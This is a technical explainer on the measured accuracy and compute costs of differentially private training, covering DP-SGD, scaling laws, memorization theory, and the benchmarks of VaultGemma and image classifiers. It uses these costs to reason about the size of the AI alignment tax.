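# The measured costs of private and certifiably robust training, and what they suggest about the overhead of AI alignment

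## What overhead means and how it is measured

Besides good performance, developers may want a machine-learning model to reveal almost nothing about any one person in its training data, to keep its answer when someone slightly alters the input, or to act as its developers and users intend. Safety techniques that serve these goals usually lower the model's score on ordinary tests, or require more computing, data, labour or time to reach the same score. A technique's overhead is this loss in performance or increase in resources, measured against the best model trained without the technique.

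AI alignment aims to make a model act as people intend, and researchers call its overhead the alignment tax. They have measured it for some current techniques, but nobody knows how large it will be for future systems. Researchers have measured the overhead of private and certifiably robust training for longer. Differentially private training limits what a model can reveal about a single record, and certifiably robust training yields predictions that provably stay the same under small changes to the input. To reason from these two overheads to the alignment tax, one has to express all three in the same units.

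### The vocabulary of training

A language model is a large mathematical function whose parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage and usually the one that takes the most computing, the model predicts the next token across a large body of text. The training loss measures how wrong those predictions are, so lower is better. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. Researchers measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic.

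A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss or accuracy from model size, data and compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted their final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the fit supplies. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows. E stays put. It is the loss of an ideal predictor, which would still make errors because text is not fully predictable.

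Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOPs, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a bigger model and more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, on a large range of tasks using the same compute. The rule has held up since. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, refitted the law under each reading, and got a ratio near 20 every time.

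The rule covers ordinary, non-private training and minimises only training loss. A developer who expects heavy use of a model often trains a smaller one for much longer, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

### The alignment tax and its three kinds

Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to a talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to the AI risk researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The talk, published as Christiano (2020), *Current work in AI alignment*, separates alignment (whether a system is trying to do what people want) from competence (whether it does this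 well). Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), noted that the tax in this scheme applies only to alignment. Extra work to make a system more competent would not count.

Overhead can take several forms, and which of them matters depends on the competition. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguished systems that lose to rivals because they perform worse, cost more, or arrive later. If AI progress became explosive once some system crossed a threshold, a project that finished 100 days after its rival would lose even if its system was twice as capable at half the price.

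Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, drew a similar division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, using figures from the time of InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions) and the first ChatGPT. A performance tax is a drop in capability relative to an unaligned baseline. It can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. A development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and most of it did not depend on the size of the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 the delay was about nine months, and reusable code and data later cut it to about three. Leike warned against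 extending that trend, because at some point more capable models will need alignment techniques that do not yet exist.

The tolerable tax varies widely with competition. Leike argued that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can switch to a cheaper model. AI systems that do alignment research do not face this pressure. If the research for a new generation of models would cost 1% of that generation's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the research's cost to only 11% of that budget.

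### From an accuracy gap to a multiplier

Most published measurements of overhead concern performance and take one of two forms. The accuracy gap is the difference in score between the constrained and the unconstrained model at equal compute and data. The compute multiplier is how many times as much compute the constrained model needs to reach the unconstrained model's score. The gap is easy to measure, since it takes two training runs, but the multiplier is more useful to someone with a budget and can be compared across tasks whose scores mean different things. Converting one to the other requires a learning curve, which gives the score at several levels of compute.

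The figures below are invented. The unconstrained model gains 2 points each time its compute doubles. Two constrained models start 4 points behind it. One improves at the same rate, while the other gains only half as much from each doubling as from the previous doubling.

| Compute (units) | Unconstrained score | Constrained, steady gains | Constrained, halving gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 66 | 66 |
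| 2 | 72 | 68 | 68 |
| 4 | 74 | 70 | 69 |
| 8 | 76 | 72 | 69.5 |
| 16 | 78 | 74 | 69.75 |

If the score rises by a steady 2 points per doubling of compute, a gap of 4 points is two doublings, so the constrained model needs 4 times the compute to score 70. In general, a gap of g points on a curve that rises steadily by b points per doubling gives a compute multiplier of 2^(g/b).

The last column shows a case where this extrapolation fails. At one unit of compute the gap is the same 4 points, and the first doubling adds the same 2 points, so an observer with only those two measurements would again report a multiplier of 4. But the gains from later doublings (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on) always add up to less than 2, however many there are. The model therefore gets closer to 70 without ever reaching it, so no finite multiplier exists.

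Researchers risk making this error because they tend to have many unconstrained models and only one or two constrained ones. They therefore often read the multiplier off the unconstrained curve, asking how much less compute an unconstrained model would need to score as badly as the constrained one. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) allows this kind of definition, with the alignment tax as the capability lost, expressed "as the training compute the drop is worth". This measure is legitimate, but it equals the compute needed to catch up only where the two curves are parallel. In the example, an unconstrained model trained with a quarter of a unit of compute would score 66 if its gains were steady at that scale too. The multiplier would then be 4 for both constrained models, even though one of them can never catch up.

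Expressing the difference between two methods as an amount of compute comes from research on AI progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) asked how much more compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to reach the capabilities of 2018. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) applied the same idea to improvements that developers add after training. It compared a smaller, enhanced model with a larger plain model that it outperforms, and used the difference in their training compute to estimate the value of the enhancement. A safety technique with a positive tax has the opposite effect, increasing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) pointed out that the compute multiplier between two methods is itself a function of compute, so a reported multiplier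 is its value at one reference point. The same caution applies to safety techniques, because if the advantage of one method over another depends on scale, a figure from small models will be wrong for large ones.

The gap can also shrink while the multiplier stays the same. Suppose a model's avoidable error halves with each fourfold increase in compute, and the constrained version always needs 4 times the compute of the plain one to reach the same error. If the plain model's avoidable error is 8 points, the constrained model's is 16 at the same compute, a gap of 8. With 16 times the compute for each, the errors fall to 2 and 4 points, a gap of 2, but the multiplier is still 4.

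### Paying in data, or at the time of use

The equivalent data multiplier is the number of times more training data the constrained model needs to match the unconstrained one. Under the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, its behavior depends on which parameter the constraint changes. If the constraint only doubles B, the developer needs 2^(1/β) times the data to bring the third term back to its old value. With β at 0.3, a round number for illustration, that is about ten times the data at every scale, and about ten times the compute, since FLOPs rise in proportion to tokens. If the constraint instead makes β smaller, so that each extra token helps less, the multiplier grows with the size of the dataset. If it raises E, more data can compensate only while the unconstrained model's loss is above the new floor.

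Using a data multiplier also assumes that more data are available. When unique data run short, developers train on the same text again, but ten passes over a dataset help less than one pass over a dataset ten times as large. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes how the value of repeated data diminishes.

A trained model can recover some of the lost performance by using more compute when it runs. Leike considered this extra compute a more natural measure than a benchmark difference. If the aligned model needs T% more compute per task to match the unaligned one, the tax is T%. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the model produces n answers and a scoring procedure picks the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 does twice the work, so its tax is 100%. For a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, Leike multiplied 4 by 10% to get a tax of 40%.

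The two figures count samples differently. The 100% for best-of-2 excludes the first answer, since the unaligned model would have had to produce one as well. Counted the same way, best-of-4 on a tenth of the tasks requires three extra answers on each of those tasks, an overhead of 30%. The 40% figure would be right for a system that first answered every task once, then discarded its answers on the hard tenth and drew four new ones for each. The difference is small here, but for a technique that sampled twice on every task, counting all the samples would raise the overhead from 100% to 200%.

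### The choice of baseline

Each of these measures compares a constrained model with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can affect the result more than the technique does. For example, the constrained model that scores 66 in the table has a twin, trained by the same recipe without the constraint, that scores 70. Another laboratory, with a better recipe and the same compute, might score 76 without the constraint. At 2 points per doubling of compute, the constrained model would need 4 times the compute to match its twin and 32 times to match the other laboratory's model. The first number isolates the effect of the constraint. The second is closer to what a developer gives up by adopting the constraint, at least if the better recipe does not work under it. If the better recipe does work, much of the second number comes from using an old recipe rather than from the constraint.

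Measuring a safety technique against a weak baseline makes its overhead look smaller than it is. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but split it better between parameters and training tokens, and it scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A safe model that scored seven points below Chinchilla would appear to have no overhead if it were compared with Gopher.

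The overhead of alignment is also hard to measure because the usual baseline is the pretrained model before any alignment training, which few customers want. InstructGPT scored lower than its pretrained baseline on some standard benchmarks, yet Leike reported that human evaluators preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. The tax was therefore positive on those benchmarks but heavily negative on human preference. A more demanding comparison would use a model fine-tuned just as carefully for usefulness but not at all for safety, but such models are rarely available.

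The measurement must also hold the amount of safety fixed, or a developer could cut the tax by aligning the model less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* therefore defines the tax for a specified method, starting model, and safety target, which consists of an evaluation and a tolerated level of failure. The evaluation is the weak point because a model can pass a test of harmlessness and still misbehave in situations that the test left out, in which case the measured tax is only the overhead of passing the test.

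Private and certifiably robust training are useful reference cases because they avoid that problem by defining the safety property exactly. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change the distribution of models that training might produce, and a number called epsilon measures how strict the limit is. The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, enforces the limit during training by clipping each example's influence and adding random noise. Certified robustness uses a certificate, which is a proof for one input that no change below a stated size, called the certified radius, alters the prediction. Two laboratories that report accuracy at the same epsilon for the same unit of data, or at the same certified radius under the same measure of change, have met the same requirement, whatever methods they used. Researchers in both fields have published such figures for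 years, often beside the accuracy of an unconstrained model, so the accuracy lost by meeting the requirement can be calculated from published results.

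## Private training: the guarantee, the algorithm and the source of its cost

### The guarantee

Differential privacy is a property of a randomized algorithm, which here means a whole training run: a dataset goes in and a model comes out. Training involves chance, so one dataset can yield many different models, each with its own probability. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

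Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the model could not depend on the data. At ε = 2, an outcome with a probability of 1% without a given record can have a probability of at most about 7.4% with it. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000. The guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) puts the usual ε below 1 for simple statistics, such as an average, and at up to 10 for deep learning, where stricter settings tend to reduce accuracy too much.

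The guide recommends a δ far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records, because an algorithm that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition. It would expose δn records on average.

The guarantee is strong in other respects. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) allowed for an attacker who knows the training method, sees the model's parameters and controls every record except the one being protected. Further processing of the finished model cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again.

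The protection a given ε offers depends on what counts as a record. Abadi and colleagues counted each labelled image as a record. For text, a record may be a sequence of fixed length or everything that one person wrote. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a private language model with one billion parameters, uses a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture includes some documents up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate record. A person whose words appear in many sequences therefore has weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. *How to DP-fy ML* gives a case where each user contributes up to 20 examples. A guarantee of ε = 2 with δ = 10^-24 for each example then gives each user a guarantee of only ε = 40 with δ = 4.7 × 10^-6, which is too weak to ensure much protection.

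The definition also leaves open how the two datasets may differ. Some researchers add or remove one record, while others replace one record with another. At the same ε, the replacement version is about twice as strong, so two accuracy figures are comparable only if they share this convention as well as the unit.

### DP-SGD step by step

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the algorithm draws a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient of their average loss. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter that points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. The algorithm then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

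One could train a model this way and add noise to the finished parameters. But nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move the final parameters of a neural network, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. DP-SGD limits the influence of each example at every step instead. Earlier researchers had trained simpler models with noisy gradients, and Abadi and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks. Each step of their algorithm goes as follows:

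1. Sample a batch. Each of the n examples enters the batch independently with probability q, so the expected batch size is B = qn.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 keeps its direction and shrinks to length 1, while a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
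4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise, which means an independent normally distributed random number for every coordinate, with standard deviation σC.
5. Divide by B to get a noisy average, and move the parameters a short way against it.
6. Add the privacy spent in this step to the running total.

After clipping, one example can change the sum by at most C, and noise with a standard deviation comparable to C hides a change of that size.

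Calculating the total privacy loss takes some theory, because simply adding up the loss at each step would greatly overstate it. The total is lower because a step reveals nothing about examples outside its randomly sampled batch, and because the noise is independent across steps. Abadi and colleagues introduced an accounting method under which the total ε grows roughly as q√T, where T is the number of steps. For batches of 1% of the dataset (q = 0.01), σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10^-5, they obtained ε ≈ 1.26. The best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same run, so the improvement comes entirely from a better proof.

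These calculations assume that training samples the data at random. Many developers instead shuffle the data and go through it in order, which is easier to program, and then report the ε for random sampling. *How to DP-fy ML* calls this practice common but inaccurate, since the best proven guarantees for shuffling are weaker.

### Noise, model size and batch size

The noise multiplier, σ, is the standard deviation of the noise on the summed gradient, in units of the clipping length. Together with the sampling rate and the number of steps, it determines ε. However, the model is updated with the average gradient, where the noise has a standard deviation of σ/B in the same units. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this the noise-batch ratio and consider it a better guide than σ to how well a model will learn.

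The noise has the same standard deviation in every coordinate, and there is one coordinate per parameter. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so with p parameters the noise on the average gradient has a total length of about

σ√p / B

The clipped gradients and their average have length at most 1 in these units, however many parameters the model has. Quadrupling the number of parameters doubles the length of the noise but does not raise this limit.

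The model in *VaultGemma* has about a billion parameters and was trained with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences. The noise per coordinate is 0.614/517,989, or about 1.2 millionths. Multiplying by the square root of a billion, about 31,600, gives a total noise length of about 0.04. With a batch of 1,024 and the same multiplier, the noise per coordinate would be 0.0006 and its total length about 19, far larger than the gradient's length, which is at most 1. The batch would have to reach about 19,400 for the noise length to fall to that maximum. With the same multiplier and a batch of 1,024, a model with 10 million parameters would have a noise length of 1.9.

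Learning is still possible when the noise vector is longer than the gradient, because the noise points in a random direction, and in a billion dimensions nearly all of it lies at right angles to the gradient. The part along the gradient has a standard deviation of only 0.0006 in the small-batch case. But the rest of the noise still moves the parameters, and random movement raises the loss wherever the loss surface curves upward. The developer can take shorter steps so that the noise averages out, but training then needs more steps, and each one weakens the privacy guarantee. Even a noise length of 0.04 may matter, because the gradients of different examples partly cancel and their average is usually much shorter than 1.

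This comparison kept the multiplier fixed. At a fixed ε, a smaller batch would allow a somewhat smaller multiplier, because each example takes part in fewer steps, but the noisy gradient would still vary more. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, split its variance into a part from the random choice of batch and a part from the privacy noise. They proved that, as the number of steps grows without limit, the required multiplier becomes proportional to the sampling rate. In that limit, halving the batch halves the noise on the sum but leaves the noise on the average unchanged, while the variance from the choice of batch goes up. With fewer steps, their calculations showed that a smaller batch also increases the privacy noise on the average. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, showed that the multiplier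 has a worst-case lower bound, which falls only very slowly as the number of updates rises.

### Bias, variance and computation

DP-SGD costs something in three ways: clipping biases the gradient, noise adds variance, and both the separate gradients and the large batches take computing.

Clipping causes bias because it shortens some gradients more than others. Suppose a model has one parameter and three examples, which pull it towards 0, 0 and 9, each with a force equal to the parameter's distance from that value. Without clipping, the parameter settles at the average, 3. If clipping limits each pull to 1, the example at 9 loses most of its influence and the parameter settles at 0.5, where two pulls of 0.5 towards 0 balance one clipped pull towards 9.

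Further training does not remove this error. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that some bias is unavoidable in DP-SGD without stronger assumptions about the gradients. In its experiments, smaller steps brought training closer to the optimum only when clipping was off. Raising the threshold C reduces the bias but adds noise, because the noise is proportional to C. *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias* (2023) describes this trade-off as the basic choice in setting C.

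In practice, the bias from clipping often does less harm than the theory allows. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) gives examples in which clipping prevents training from converging, but notes that DP-SGD often remains effective with a low threshold. This may be because the errors from clipping largely cancel when the gradients of individual examples scatter symmetrically around their average. *How to DP-fy ML* reports nearly symmetric gradients in some image classifiers.

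Variance is usually the larger problem. Ordinary training has variance too, because a batch is only a sample of the data, but in most practical settings the privacy noise is larger. McKenna and colleagues therefore made the noise-batch ratio one of the inputs to their scaling laws for private training. The noise also changes the tradeoff between batch size and number of steps. In ordinary training, up to a certain batch size, a developer can halve the batch and double the steps with little effect on the result. In private training, each step adds new noise whatever the batch size, so a larger batch spreads that noise over more examples.

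The added computation comes partly from handling each example's gradient separately. Ordinary software computes the sum of the gradients directly, using large matrix multiplications that run fast on parallel hardware, but clipping requires the length of each one. Some implementations handled the examples one at a time, and in 2023 *How to DP-fy ML* still described this as the slowest part of DP-SGD. Newer software clips many examples in parallel. According to McKenna and colleagues, clipping and noising then add so little arithmetic that the usual estimate of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token still holds.

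Most of the extra compute now comes from large batches. Each update in *VaultGemma* processes about 530 million tokens, some 500 times as many as a batch of 1,024 sequences would. Google's team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens partly to make such batches practical. A developer can avoid much of the accuracy loss from noise by using more compute for larger batches.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

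A better algorithm might reduce all of these costs, but it could not remove them in every case. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved a limit that applies to any private algorithm. They studied convex problems, in which the loss surface has no separate valleys for training to get stuck in, and scaled both the steepness of each example's loss and the width of the permitted parameter region to 1. For every (ε, δ)-private algorithm with δ well below 1/n, there is a dataset of n examples on which, with probability at least one third, the average loss exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

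min(1, √p / (εn))

where p is again the number of parameters. (Bassily and colleagues state the bound for the loss summed over all examples, which is n times as large.)

The proof uses a simple task in which each example is a vector of p entries, each either +1/√p or −1/√p, and the best model points in the same direction as the sum of the examples. An algorithm that came close to the best model would reveal the average of each entry across the examples, and no private algorithm can release p such averages accurately from too little data.

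A developer who halves ε or quadruples the number of parameters needs twice as many examples to keep the bound constant. Bassily and colleagues showed that a noisy version of SGD reaches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so the bound is nearly tight for these problems. But their algorithm takes n² steps for n examples, which is a trillion steps for a million examples.

For loss on new data, *How to DP-fy ML* gives the corresponding rate as 1/√n + √p/(εn), ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the ordinary error of learning from a finite sample, which is present even without privacy. The second is the error added by privacy, and it falls faster as n grows. With 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples, but at a million examples the privacy term is only a tenth of the other. For a fixed model and a fixed ε, the share of the error due to privacy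 therefore approaches zero as data accumulate. If the model instead grows in proportion to the data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for ordinary training, both terms fall as 1/√n and their ratio stays the same.

These formulas are a weak guide to neural networks. They describe the worst-case dataset, while real data are usually easier to learn from, and for some simple model families the dependence on p can disappear. The training loss of a neural network is also not convex, so no theorem guarantees that DP-SGD will find the best parameters or even converge. The formulas could therefore be wrong in either direction.

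Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a reason, unrelated to the number of parameters, why private training loses accuracy. A class such as "bird" contains many kinds of image, with different species, angles and backgrounds. A few kinds are common and very many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A good share of the examples in a dataset will be the only one of their kind. A learning algorithm may be unable to infer the label of such a singleton from the rest of the data, and can then get it right only by memorizing it.

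Feldman defines memorization of an example as the probability that the model predicts its label correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. Memorizing a singleton improves accuracy if its kind has a frequency of around 1/n, because more cases of that kind will turn up later. If the kind is far rarer, memorizing it doesn't help. These two cases can't be told apart from a single example, so an algorithm has to memorize both to achieve the best accuracy.

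Failing to fit singletons, the examples that are the only ones of their kind, can cause a large loss of accuracy. Feldman considers 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then singletons. In a task with ten classes, the best possible algorithm errs on about 15% of new cases, and an algorithm that does not fit the singletons errs on about 7 percentage points more.

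Differential privacy limits memorization directly. If the other examples reveal nothing about a singleton's label, a private model can predict it with probability at most e^ε times that of the best guess, plus δ. With ten equally likely classes and ε = 1, this limit is about 27%. It reaches 100%, and so stops constraining the model, at ε = 2.3, or at about 6.9 with 1,000 equally likely classes. Feldman's theorem therefore explains the accuracy lost under strict privacy better than the accuracy lost at the looser settings common in deep learning. At those settings, DP-SGD may still suppress rare examples through clipping and noise, as with the three pulls above, but the definition of privacy does not require it to.

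How the accuracy loss changes with more data depends on what the new data contain. Feldman calculated the loss from capping memorization at one half, which in a ten-class task corresponds to an ε of about 1.8. With 5,000 kinds, the loss is 3.5 percentage points at 10,000 examples and 1.5 points at 50,000, because kinds that were rare in the smaller dataset are no longer rare in the larger one. If the number of kinds also grows fivefold, to 25,000, the loss at 50,000 examples is 3.1 points, only slightly below the original 3.5. The same cap also affects groups unequally. In a dataset that combines the two 5,000-kind cases, the group with 10,000 examples loses more than twice as much accuracy as the group with 50,000.

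According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on images and language have supported Feldman's account, but it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. Feldman's model may leave out part of the accuracy loss. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of the features they contain. If so, a model that cannot memorize these examples loses accuracy on those combinations as well as on the rare kinds of example.

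## What private training has cost in accuracy and compute

### A language model trained privately from scratch

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, then the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Nobody appears to have released a larger one since. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still used it in June as the example of private training at production scale.

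VaultGemma has one billion parameters and a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but it can learn facts that recur across many. Google trained it on the same data mixture as an earlier model, Gemma 2, and used scaling laws for private training to help choose the batch size and number of steps.

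*VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size, and with the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The scores below are percentages, and the last column gives roughly what a model could score by guessing.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | No knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 (doubtful) | 25 |
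| ARC-Easy | Easier school science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 | 25 |
| HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation of a passage | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 | 25 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 | 50 |
| SIQA | Common sense about social situations | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given | 33 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 | 62 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia, with no options to choose from | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 | 0 |

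VaultGemma scores 14 points below Gemma 3 1B on average, but some tests leave less room for a gap than others. On SIQA the gap is only 3 points, and Gemma 3 itself scores just 16 points above guessing. The gap is widest on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce a fact from memory.

Two of VaultGemma's scores are hardly better than a model could get without understanding the questions. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, most with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, typically give or take 1.3 points. VaultGemma scored only 1.45 points above 25%. On BoolQ, about 62% of the correct answers are "yes", so answering "yes" every time would match VaultGemma's score. Scores this low cannot fall much further, so the 12-point gap on ARC-Challenge mostly reflects Gemma 3 1B's own low score, and a stronger baseline would have produced a larger gap.

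GPT-2's listed ARC-Challenge score of 39.78 is almost certainly a mistake. It would put GPT-2 ahead of Gemma 3 1B on the harder science questions, though GPT-2 is 20 points behind on the easier ones. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) gives the same GPT-2 model 25.0, which is chance level, while its BoolQ score of 61.8 for the model agrees with Google's. Several newer open models of about the same size, trained on far more text, also score well below 39.78. *Arkios* (2026) lists scores of 26 to 31 for three of them, and *Xmodel-2 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 to 31 for a similar group, although a stronger model in that comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reaches 41. The 39.78 may belong in the empty SIQA cell, since *Textbooks Are All You Need II* gives GPT-2 a SIQA score of 39.4.

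Google concluded from the comparison that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The gap in dates is somewhat larger, because OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 in February 2019, six and a half years before VaultGemma. The scores fit the claim only loosely. Excluding the doubtful entry, VaultGemma is ahead on TriviaQA, level on ARC-Easy and BoolQ, and behind on PIQA and, by 9 points, on HellaSwag. A lag in years is also hard to convert into lost accuracy or extra compute, since it depends on how fast ordinary models improved over that period.

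### The baseline and the compute behind it

Gemma 3 1B matches VaultGemma in size but not in training data or recipe. It belongs to a later generation, so some of its lead over VaultGemma has nothing to do with privacy. Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's training data mixture but has more than twice as many parameters. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) notes that no non-private model matches VaultGemma in both size and training data.

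The loss looks much larger in a comparison with Gemma 2 2B. Google's model card for Gemma 2 lists scores of 73.0 on HellaSwag and 59.4 on TriviaQA, which are 34 and 48 points higher than VaultGemma's. The HellaSwag comparison assumes that both models saw ten worked examples in the prompt. Google states this in VaultGemma's model card, but in the technical report it describes the same score as obtained without examples.

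Both ordinary models also benefited from distillation, a method Google used to train them in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one. VaultGemma could not use this method because a larger model trained without privacy on the same data could pass on information about individual records, and the privacy guarantee would no longer hold.

None of these comparisons holds compute equal, and this time the private model used more. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each. That comes to some 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. According to Google's technical reports, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B each trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, VaultGemma used about 26 times the compute of Gemma 3 1B and about ten times that of Gemma 2 2B, not counting the compute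 used for the larger models that those two were trained to imitate.

With equal compute, VaultGemma would presumably have scored even lower. Private training at ε = 2 would need more than 26 times the compute of Gemma 3 1B to match its scores, if any amount would be enough. Some of that multiplier is due to Gemma 3's newer recipe and to distillation. Isolating the part due to privacy would require a model trained the same way as VaultGemma but without clipping or noise, and Google has not published one.

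### Image classifiers

Researchers measured how much privacy reduces accuracy in image classification for years before anyone could train a useful language model privately. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada et al., 2022) is still a common reference point. Trained only on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the paper's private network reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8, up from a previous best of 71.7%. The same kind of network reaches about 95% without privacy.

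The ten-point gain came from larger batches, a deeper network, careful tuning, and averaging each image's gradient over several altered copies of the image before clipping. None of these changes relaxed the privacy guarantee, so much of the accuracy loss that earlier papers had attributed to privacy came from using DP-SGD badly.

The loss was far greater on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Training from scratch at ε = 8, De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy, while the same type of network trained without privacy reaches about 76%. A year later, *TAN Without a Burn* (Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles, 2023) raised the private figure to about 39%. ImageNet has more images than CIFAR-10 but a hundred times as many classes, so it has only about 1,300 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

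Pretraining removed most of this gap. De and colleagues took a network pretrained on a huge internal Google image collection and fine-tuned it privately on ImageNet. It reached 86.7% accuracy at ε = 8, 4.3 points below the best non-private result of the time, and 83.8% even at ε = 0.5. However, the privacy guarantee covered only the ImageNet images.

Some later work extended the privacy guarantee to the large pretraining dataset. In *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) privately trained a model to caption 233 million images from the web. They then fitted a simple classifier to the model's features and got 65.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56.5% for the best earlier model of this kind. With enough images, private training can produce features that are useful for other tasks, although the result is still about 20 points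 below what De and colleagues achieved with ordinary pretraining.

### Fine-tuning language models

Privacy also reduces language models' accuracy much less when it applies only to fine-tuning. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2022), Yu, Naik and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and similar methods, which leave the pretrained parameters unchanged and train a small number of added ones. One of their tests was MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa-large (about 355 million parameters) scored 87.8% at ε = 6.7 and 90.2% without privacy. The smaller RoBERTa-base scored 83.5% with privacy, about 4 points below its score without it.

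The larger model thus lost less. Yu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-2 to turn structured data into sentences. With private training, four versions of GPT-2, from smallest to largest, scored 38.5, 42.0, 43.1 and 43.8 on a measure of overlap with human-written sentences. The non-private score was 48.1.

This seems to contradict the formula in which the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. A pretrained model probably already contains most of what the task needs, so fine-tuning has to change its behavior in only a few directions, and noise in the others does little damage. LoRA's small number of trained parameters is a less likely explanation, because *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports about 87% accuracy on MNLI at ε = 8 after updating every parameter of RoBERTa-large.

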